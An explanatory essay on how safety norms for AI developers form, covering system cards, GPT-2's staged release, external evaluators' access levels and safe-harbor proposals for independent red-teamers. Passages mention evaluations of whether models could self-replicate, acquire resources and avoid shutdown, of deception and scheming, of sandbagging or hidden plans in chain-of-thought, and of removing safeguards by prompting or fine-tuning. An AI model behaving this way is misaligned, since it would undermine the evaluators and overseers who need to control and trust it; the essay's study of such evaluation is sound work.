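# How safety norms for generative AI form through outside research and shared evaluation

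## What a safety norm is, and what outside evaluation involves

Generative AI models produce text, images, code and other material on request. A fairly small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Before launching a model, a developer has to decide which dangers to test for, whether to let outsiders do some of the testing, and how much of the results to publish. Laws determine part of this, and for the rest developers look at what their competitors do and which omissions draw criticism from researchers and journalists.

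A norm is a practice that members of a group follow partly because others follow it and expect it of them. One example is publishing a system card (some companies say "model card"), a document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Leading American developers usually publish one, and their researchers complain when a competitor doesn't.

### How a norm differs from a habit, a standard, a promise and a law

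A habit doesn't depend on other people. People brush their teeth whether or not they think their neighbours do. If a developer wrote up its safety tests for its own engineers, and would keep doing so even if every rival stopped, that would also be a habit.

A technical standard is a written specification that a company can adopt or ignore. For instance, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A standard becomes part of a norm once developers expect one another to follow it.

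Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law enforces. At the White House in July 2023, several companies promised to publish reports on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI did not join them, but it signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies may not keep these promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without its safety report, in apparent breach of its promise.

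California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires developers of frontier models (roughly, the most capable ones) to publish a "transparency report" before they deploy a new one, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The required minimum is thin. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise the steps they took under their own published safety frameworks. So developers in California must now publish something, but much of what readers look for in a system card still depends on what the developers' peers expect.

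### Testing whether a norm exists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out a test proposed by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. People follow a norm because they prefer to, provided they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough of the relevant group conforms in situations of this type. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of the group expects them to conform and may punish them if they don't. If they lose either belief, their reason to conform weakens or disappears.

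The condition matters because a norm usually requires something that is not in a member's immediate interest. Suppose two developers face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to publish a card. Publishing takes time and gives critics material, so each would most like to skip it while the other publishes. Bicchieri claims that a norm changes the players' preferences and therefore the game. The table applies her payoffs to the two developers and ranks the four outcomes from the first developer's perspective.

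| What the developers do | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both publish | Second | Best |
| First skips, second publishes | Best | Third |
| First publishes, second skips | Worst | Worst |
| Both skip | Third | Second |

Without the norm, a developer does better to skip publishing whatever the other developer does, but with the norm, each does best by matching the other. This makes it stable for both to publish, but also for both to skip. If developers come to believe that their rivals have stopped publishing, the norm gives them no reason to continue.

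xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, and the reaction suggests that publishing one is a norm. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak remarked that labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek customarily publish cards, which is a plain statement of the empirical expectation. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices. His criticism shows the normative expectation and is also a mild sanction. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, Fortune (2025) reported.

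This is decent evidence, but indirect. Bicchieri's conditions concern what the people deciding at xAI believed, and the two critics worked for competitors.

The group that shares the norm may also be smaller than Barak's list suggests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, had released since 2021. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 releases had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The count starts two years before the White House promises, so it may understate recent practice, and SemiAnalysis offered no comparable figure for American companies. Still, the low count suggests that the norm does not bind developers everywhere.

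### Three stages in the life of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), a political science study of how norms spread among states, found a recurring pattern of emergence, cascade and internalisation.

During emergence, committed advocates ("norm entrepreneurs") try to persuade a critical mass to adopt a practice. Many norms never reach that tipping point. When one does, a cascade begins, in which others adopt the norm with little pressure at home because they want to belong, look legitimate and think well of themselves. Internalisation is the final stage, when people take the norm so much for granted that they no longer debate it. The paper's main example is women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted over more than eighty years, up to 1930, and some forty-eight more adopted in the next twenty.

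For system cards, the evidence of an emerging norm would be that researchers and a few developers were arguing for cards to exist, and that each new card could be traced to somebody who pushed for it. In a cascade, companies would start publishing cards without such a campaign, and those that didn't would make excuses. Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as good evidence of a norm. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Once the norm was internalised, cards would appear on launch day and nobody would remark on it.

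On this reading, the card had passed emergence by 2025 but was well short of internalisation, since missing cards still made the news. A cascade is harder to establish. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity. A cascade would lead a company that rivals had criticised to publish such a card, but California had passed SB 53 by then, and xAI could have published it to comply with the law.

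The model also needs some care when applied to companies instead of states. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm. With perhaps a dozen developers at the frontier, a third is four companies, and it matters a great deal which four. Their concept of a "critical" state, one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, probably applies to companies better than the one-third threshold does.

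### What "release" means

Much of what developers expect of one another concerns release, which means giving people outside the developer access to a model or to its weights, code, data or description. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training; anyone who has them can run the model.) In 2022, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, split the release decision into four questions and proposed a review board to work out the answers. The paper covered only access for research, but the questions suit commercial launches too.

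- **What?** Some assets let outsiders use an existing model: answers the developer obtains on their behalf, an interface they can query, or the weights. Others help them build one, such as a paper, the training code, the data or computing power.
- **To whom?** Liang and colleagues describe three rings: colleagues the developer trusts, applicants it approves after a public call, and the general public.
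- **When?** Each widening should wait for conditions, for instance a passed safety test or enough time for analysis. It also depends on what comparable models are already available.
- **How?** A developer has to maintain a release. Users need a way to report failures, and the developer should tell them when it changes or withdraws the model.

A system card releases a description of the model to the public, and the timing of that release has caused much of the trouble. Google and OpenAI had both launched models ahead of their cards before the Grok 4 affair. A late card can still inform users, but outsiders can't use it to object before the model is launched.

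### Who does the evaluating

The results in a card come from evaluations. An evaluator typically gives a model questions or staged tasks and studies its responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves. Red teaming is the adversarial version, in which testers try to make the system fail or cause harm. Some evaluators also assess the company's safety procedures.

Developers do much of the safety evaluation themselves. They know their models best and can test them at any stage of training, but they also have a product to sell. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, compare developers' position with that of tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and find problems that it missed or preferred not to look for.

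Not every external evaluator is independent. A developer may hire a contractor, choose the questions and decide whether anyone sees the answers. The contractor's staff bring fresh expertise and are not employees, so they count as external in the broad sense, but the developer still runs the exercise. According to Anderljung and colleagues, a more independent evaluation would require the developer to give up some control over who selects and pays the evaluators, which questions and methods they use, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. A developer that controls access can block an evaluation by refusing it. A third party is independent if most decisions about the evaluation are outside the developer's control, so independence is a matter of degree. METR, for example, takes no fees from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms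 with them because it needs access to unreleased models and uses their products for free, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit known for measuring the length and difficulty of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive or scheme against their users. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems and helps write standards for evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

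### What different levels of access reveal

What any of these bodies can find out depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the kinds of access a developer can give, drawing on company reports, earlier research and conversations with experts.

An evaluator who tests a model through its public interface with an ordinary account learns what ordinary users can get out of it, including whether they can get around its safeguards with prompts. But when the model refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have carried it out. Query limits may also leave too few results for reliable statistics. If the interface opens only at launch, the findings come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

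**Versions without safeguards.** Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not gone through the training that teaches it to refuse, and can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. The evaluator can then estimate the most harm the model could do and, by comparison, how much protection the safeguards add. The evaluator can still miss behaviour that their prompts fail to bring out. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 1,000 attempts.

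Many models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Reading these steps helps an evaluator tell whether a model can't do a task, is declining to do it, or is underperforming for some other reason. It can also reveal dangerous plans that don't appear in the final answer. But the written steps may not match the process that produced the answer, so the absence of anything worrying in them is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

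All of this is still "black-box" access, in which the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations.

In **fine-tuning**, the evaluator trains the model further on examples of its own choosing. This can draw out abilities that prompting misses, and it shows how easily a customer with the same option could undo the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, along with seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. The evaluator can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is, instead of waiting for it to turn up. The developer has reason to hesitate before sharing them, because an evaluator can also use them to work out parts of the model's design. Even successful fine-tuning doesn't show where in the model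 the behaviour comes from.

With full "white-box" access to a model's weights, an evaluator can observe and change the model's internal states, search systematically for failures, and look for internal patterns associated with behaviors such as lying. The developer can provide the tools for this on its own servers or premises, so the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to give the most accurate results, based partly on experiments with models whose weights anyone can download. But an evaluator can't learn from the weights how the developer tested the model or what filters and tools it will add to the finished product.

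**Internal records and staff.** Internal documents and conversations with staff can fill those gaps. Full test reports and transcripts let an evaluator check whether the developer tried hard enough to elicit a capability, or published only the scores it obtained with safeguards on. Staff can explain decisions that nobody wrote down. Developers often offer far less. In one case, METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator with full records still needs access to the model, because records can't reveal a fault the company never looked for.

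The amount of time evaluators get limits all six. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra and cut back its assessment. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or rerun those that failed.

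### Five views and three disputed questions

People who want outside evaluation to become a settled norm disagree about how to achieve that. Some think independent researchers mainly need protection from lawsuits and account bans, as in software security. Others would build an auditing profession like the one in finance. A third group would place evaluators inside the companies, as in nuclear power, and a fourth wants governments to set and enforce the rules, as they do for medicines and aircraft. A fifth group thinks the tests are not yet good enough to support a norm and would start with shared methods, as crash testing did for cars. The choice depends largely on three disputed questions: whether outside findings change what developers do, whether voluntary norms last under competition, and whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they assess.

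## How outside testing became part of model release, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. The model could often write several coherent paragraphs on a subject the user chose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible abuses, including writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online and mass-producing spam. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, its training code and its dataset.

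OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and it did not claim that its decision would prevent misuse. It hoped only to limit how many people did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss the issue. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. Researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had debated publishing dangerous findings for years, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to have their own case to discuss.

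Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was open about setting a precedent. He said AI researchers would need a great many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them if none existed (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur", Finnemore and Sikkink's term for an early advocate of a norm.

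### Four versions of GPT-2

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal with a procedure it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The table gives each version's size in parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and OpenAI's main reasons for releasing it.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
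| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with it |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | No attempts at misuse found, and several useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing to readers than the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

Four research organisations also studied the full model before its public release. They worked under a non-commercial contract, which OpenAI published so that other labs could reuse it. According to OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), partners had to let the lab review their work before publishing it. The first well-known case of outside testing therefore already raised the question of who sees an evaluator's findings first.

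The partners measured some things that people had previously only guessed at. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news articles, and in one group 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the GPT-2 figure partly reflects human selection. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for them. Teams in Oregon and Texas studied the model's biases and how easily software could detect its text.

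OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the lab had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. With lower accuracy, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If, for example, 100 out of 10,000 articles were synthetic and the detector also misjudged 5 per cent of the human-written ones, it would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 genuine ones.

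OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan to publish the full model within a few months. The plan didn't change, but OpenAI did use the findings in its decision. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that the increase of only 0.19 points from the August version to the full model made it more inclined to release the full model.

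This reasoning compares each version with the one already available, so every release makes the next look less risky, and a developer that takes small enough steps could eventually justify releasing almost any model. By November, other groups had also published models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it finished the sequence partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

### The charge of hype, and who copied OpenAI

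CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recalled at the end of the year that people in AI policy had mostly welcomed the decision, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as an attempt to attract media attention. The researchers also complained that they couldn't replicate or verify work that OpenAI kept private.

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton criticized OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He granted that fake text posed some risk to society. But he considered GPT-2 good mainstream work of a kind that dozens of equally strong labs might produce within a month or two, so he couldn't see what withholding it achieved. He thought OpenAI's worries might be sincere, but that it had probably orchestrated the press coverage.

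The way OpenAI announced GPT-2 made things worse. It briefed selected journalists in advance, while Matt Gardner, a language researcher, said that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI later explained it was concerned about text generators in general and had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous, but by then the public had read in headlines that it was. The digital rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up, but took no position on whether it should have withheld the model.

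The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full GPT-2 model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that developers had to start considering misuse before release. The critics were probably right that GPT-2 itself didn't justify the alarm, but the precedent may still have been worth setting. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that people would now see it as an option.

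Some organizations delayed or limited the release of their models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of their text generator, Grover. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and tools, decided not to release a large model. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its system and explained that this matched the size of the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. By Bicchieri's test, AI21 Labs' decision is better evidence of a norm than any statement of principle, because the company had looked at what others did and matched it.

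Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, made an open-source version. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text they had generated.

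OpenAI spoke to more than five groups that had replicated the model. It found these conversations difficult because they concerned proprietary systems, and it often didn't know whom to contact. The practice spread through personal contact among a small number of people, and one determined group could undo it.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was another example in 2022. Its developer, Stability AI, first offered the model through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports the case and estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

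### What AI could borrow from dual-use science

OpenAI had pointed to other fields that handle "dual-use" research, meaning work that can help or harm depending on who uses it. The best-known precedent is a 1975 meeting of molecular biologists at Asilomar, in California. Biologists had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another (recombinant DNA), and some feared that they would create a dangerous microbe. They suspended certain experiments before the meeting, where they agreed to resume most of the work with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then issued similar guidelines and required the scientists it funded to follow them.

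AI researchers have borrowed Asilomar's name as well as its example. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published the "Asilomar AI principles". In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) draw on the history of biotechnology to criticise these principles.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include OpenAI and other AI companies, took up the comparison with dual-use science. According to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley's *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, the Partnership hosted a dinner with OpenAI in early March 2019 to ask whether researchers could review risky work before publishing it. It then began a project on publication norms and looked for lessons in other fields.

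Nuclear weapons research offered the most restrictive model. The Manhattan Project let only a few vetted people see its work, and American policy still treats information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", or classified by default until a formal review releases it. The Partnership on AI did not recommend anything like this, and noted that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster some people thought the nuclear field needed more transparency.

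Biology's publication norms were less settled. In 2012 the journal *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on how H5N1 avian flu could spread between mammals, but eventually published the work. In 2018 another journal published a paper describing how to synthesise horsepox, despite microbiologists' concern that this could help someone bring back smallpox. The Partnership concluded that biologists had not resolved whether to publish such research either. It was more interested in biology's laboratory safety levels, which match precautions to risk, and suggested that AI research might have similar levels, each with its own publication strategy.

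Computer security had the clearest rule, which is that someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells the company that maintains it before telling the public. The Partnership saw that this rule fits AI badly because there may be nobody to tell. If a researcher discovers how to make realistic fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which no company can patch. The researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work, and asking around might reveal that the technique exists.

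The older cases also had gatekeepers that AI lacked. Biologists needed grants from the National Institutes of Health, and the flu researchers needed a journal to accept their paper. An AI company with its own computers and website needs neither, so a publication norm works only if the company itself accepts it.

The Partnership worried that a competitor might use a careful developer's delay to launch a similar system first. It also worried that a company might keep its work secret for commercial reasons and call this responsibility. Some critics suspected OpenAI of something similar. The Partnership advised treating openness as a spectrum. A researcher could publish in stages, set a publication date in advance, wait for an outside event such as a rival's publication, or share the work only with people who ask for access.

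Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) set out six recommendations from the project for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. By then NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had required authors to discuss the social effects of their work, and the Partnership on AI counted both this requirement and GPT-2 as early trials. But the recommendations were aimed at people who publish papers, while the most capable models were becoming commercial products.

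### A board to decide who gets access

Under staged release, the developer chose who would see the model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, warned that auditors may therefore fear losing access if they share unflattering results. ("Foundation model" is Stanford's term for a large model that others can adapt to many uses.) The report suggested that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, should decide who gets early access.

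The following year Liang and colleagues developed the idea into a foundation models review board. Developers were then far apart. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release, OpenAI offered the public an interface, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. The Liang and colleagues proposal did not try to decide which of them was right. It set out a procedure for handling requests from researchers:

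1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, with the goals, the access and computing power needed, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members review it, including the developer, and may question the researcher or negotiate over the access. The chairs then recommend approval, rejection or deferral.
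4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher the access.

Liang and colleagues claimed that norms would emerge from a series of such decisions. People find it hard to agree on how open AI should be in general, but easier to say whether a particular researcher should get a particular model's weights to study, for instance, what it has memorised. As with case law, enough of these decisions would give developers and researchers a fair idea of what to expect from each other.

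The claim is plausible, and GPT-2 offers some support, since AI21 Labs needed only two concrete cases to know what size of model to publish. But people can only follow decisions they know about, so the proposal recommended transparency unless there were compelling reasons for confidentiality. Developers would have kept a veto over the board's decisions, and the board's only real sanction was that any veto would be made public. The board would have had no say over commercial launches.

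### GPT-4 and the limits of early access

Less than a year later, as OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-4, it chose its outside testers itself. One was ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help, and its preliminary finding was that GPT-4 was ineffective at this.

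OpenAI reported the test in GPT-4's system card in March 2023, with serious reservations. ARC Evals had tested several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them. It never had the version OpenAI launched, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and both differences might matter for the dangers under study. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could judge those dangers reliably, but the company released GPT-4 without that testing.

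People began to describe ARC Evals, later renamed METR, as an auditor. METR later published a correction saying that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Those exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. Neither company had formally committed to considering the results when deciding whether to launch, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

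The correction is unusual because METR stood to benefit from the reputation. METR said that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access, and asked for them. The GPT-4 test still set a precedent, because a developer had let outsiders look for dangerous capabilities before launch and had told the public about it, including the parts that reflected badly on the test. The easiest parts for other developers to copy were a short period of early access and a paragraph in the system card.

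### From single tests to common promises

Governments then asked companies for general promises of outside testing. At the White House in July 2023, the companies that promised public reports also promised internal and external testing before release. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which extended the promises beyond the American companies that had made the first ones.

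The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would explain in its framework which risks would be intolerable, how it would recognise them, and how it would keep risks below that level. If it couldn't, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The companies made weaker commitments on outside testing. They would consider the results of external evaluations where appropriate and explain how outsiders helped assess risks, if they did, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by disclosing that.

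The British and American government AI safety institutes began to test models before launch, including OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August.

Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, though o3 did well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, in up to 70 per cent of cases on some tests. This reduced their errors but made them less useful.

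A competitor has the expertise to run such tests and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to go easy if it expects the same treatment in return. The public can't tell from one exchange which motive is stronger. The tests came too late to affect any launch, and neither company committed to repeating them. Still, rivals had shown that they could share access and publish criticism of each other without a regulator requiring it, which OpenAI had found hard to arrange in 2019.

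### What was customary by the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, a leading American developer was expected to test a major new model for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety framework, and issue a system card at or near launch. The reaction to Grok 4 suggests that publishing a system card was no longer just an emerging norm. Dan Hendrycks' excuse that xAI had run the tests suggests that running them was a recognised obligation.

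Testing by outsiders was at an earlier stage, and the evidence fits late emergence better than a cascade. Outside testing had advocates, repeated examples and a place in international commitments, but the dispute over Grok 4 was not about who had done the testing. If outside testing had become a norm in its own right, companies that skipped it would probably have had to justify that too.

Developers still decided most of the details, including which models outsiders tested, which outsiders tested them, how long they had, whether they could fine-tune the model and what they could publish. Researchers who tested a model without an invitation had no general promise that the developer wouldn't suspend or sue them. A bad result didn't oblige a developer to delay a launch unless its own framework said so. California's SB 53 changed little of this. It requires large developers to disclose how far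 third-party evaluators were involved, but doesn't require them to involve any.

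## The view that independent researchers need protection, as in software security

Many people test AI models uninvited. They open an ordinary account, look for ways to make the model misbehave, and publish what they find. This often breaks the developer's terms of service, which forbid users from eliciting harmful material for any reason. One group of researchers, mostly at American universities, thinks developers should start by promising not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith.

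The group mainly argues that a large and varied crowd of testers will find problems that a few chosen testers miss. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note that ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users and doubt that any company's safety team is large or diverse enough to represent all of those users. Outside researchers had already found that safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove them by fine-tuning a model through the developer's service.

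Developers invite some outside researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider this a poor substitute for protecting independent research. A company may favour people it knows or expects to agree with it, and some applicants never hear back. Criminals ignore terms of service, so the rules mostly deter people who would report flaws.

The group also doesn't want AI developers to copy social media companies, which used their terms of service to keep out researchers and journalists. AI developers have even more control, because people need an account to use most leading models and nobody else can see the answers they get. Longpre and colleagues call protection a minimum and would also like researchers to have earlier and deeper access. Their proposal doesn't rule out the audits with privileged access that other people would put first.

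### The 2024 study of seven developers

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers. They asked what access each one gave researchers, whether it paid for reports of flaws, whether it promised not to sue, and how it treated users who broke its rules. The table shows their ratings on the last two questions.

| Developer | Promise not to sue researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users reasons | Hears appeals |
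|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Allows stress testing, but no legal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

Most of the promises covered research on traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, but not research that got a model to produce hate speech or dangerous instructions. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the promise least reliable when the findings embarrass the company. OpenAI's promise was the broadest because it added "academic model safety research" in January 2024, after reading a draft of the study.

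The study also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended the accounts of public-interest researchers, Midjourney most often. It details only one case, to protect the researchers' anonymity. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the study's co-authors, found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning or explanation. Each suspension cost him his subscription fee, and he couldn't easily open a new account because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

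Anyone could check the comparison of policies, but the evidence that those policies discouraged research is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do this kind of work. The authors acknowledge this and add that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. Nobody counted the projects that researchers had abandoned. At a workshop in October 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, said that real examples of discouraged research would greatly help the campaign, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog.

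### Legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues ask each developer for two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, in which the developer agrees not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. Researchers worry most about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. The developer would declare the research authorised, give up any claim under Section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms of service that forbid the research.

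In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Any dispute would be decided on what the researcher did, and the company would not be the only judge of good faith.

This protection is limited because a company can't promise that the state won't prosecute, and producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose. The legal danger to independent AI researchers was largely hypothetical in 2024. The nearest example in the study is OpenAI's claim, in response to a copyright lawsuit from the *New York Times*, that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather its evidence.

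A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict researchers' accounts. It is harder to deliver, because a researcher who asks a model for dangerous instructions looks just like a criminal who does. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell them apart:

- **Before the research.** Developers let trusted universities or nonprofits hand out access and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.
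- **After a suspension.** Researchers register their plans in advance. If the developer's systems flag an account, staff check its activity against the registered plan. A researcher who still loses access can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets an answer within a fixed time such as 30 days.

Both methods favour people backed by an institution. One test in the detailed version of the appeals scheme is whether the account holder belongs to a recognised research organisation. Southen, an independent artist, might have failed it, although he is the sort of unexpected tester the group wants to protect.

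Critics may also worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, so anyone who misuses a model remains liable. This reply works for the legal promise but less well for the technical one, since a false researcher could do harm before anyone reviewed the account. They believe the benefits outweigh this risk, but accept that the question needs more evidence and that they have not fully dealt with the counterarguments.

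### How software security reached its norms

The group takes its model from software security, where companies now routinely invite strangers to report flaws. That practice took more than thirty years to develop, and most of its rules came out of a particular conflict.

In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and administrators at different sites struggled to share what they knew. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding what became the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT collected reports of flaws, passed them privately to the companies concerned, and issued public warnings.

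Researchers soon complained that companies left these flaws unfixed for months or years because customers didn't know about them. Supporters of "full disclosure" published all the details at once, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. Companies objected that this helped attackers before customers could protect themselves. The compromise, called coordinated disclosure, was to tell the company first and publish after a fixed deadline. In 2000 CERT announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix was ready. Google's Project Zero team, founded in 2014, made 90 days the best-known deadline.

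Confusion also arose because security firms each labelled flaws in their own way. The CVE list, begun in 1999, gives every publicly known flaw a single number. Shared systems for classifying weaknesses and scoring their severity followed only in the mid-2000s, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024).

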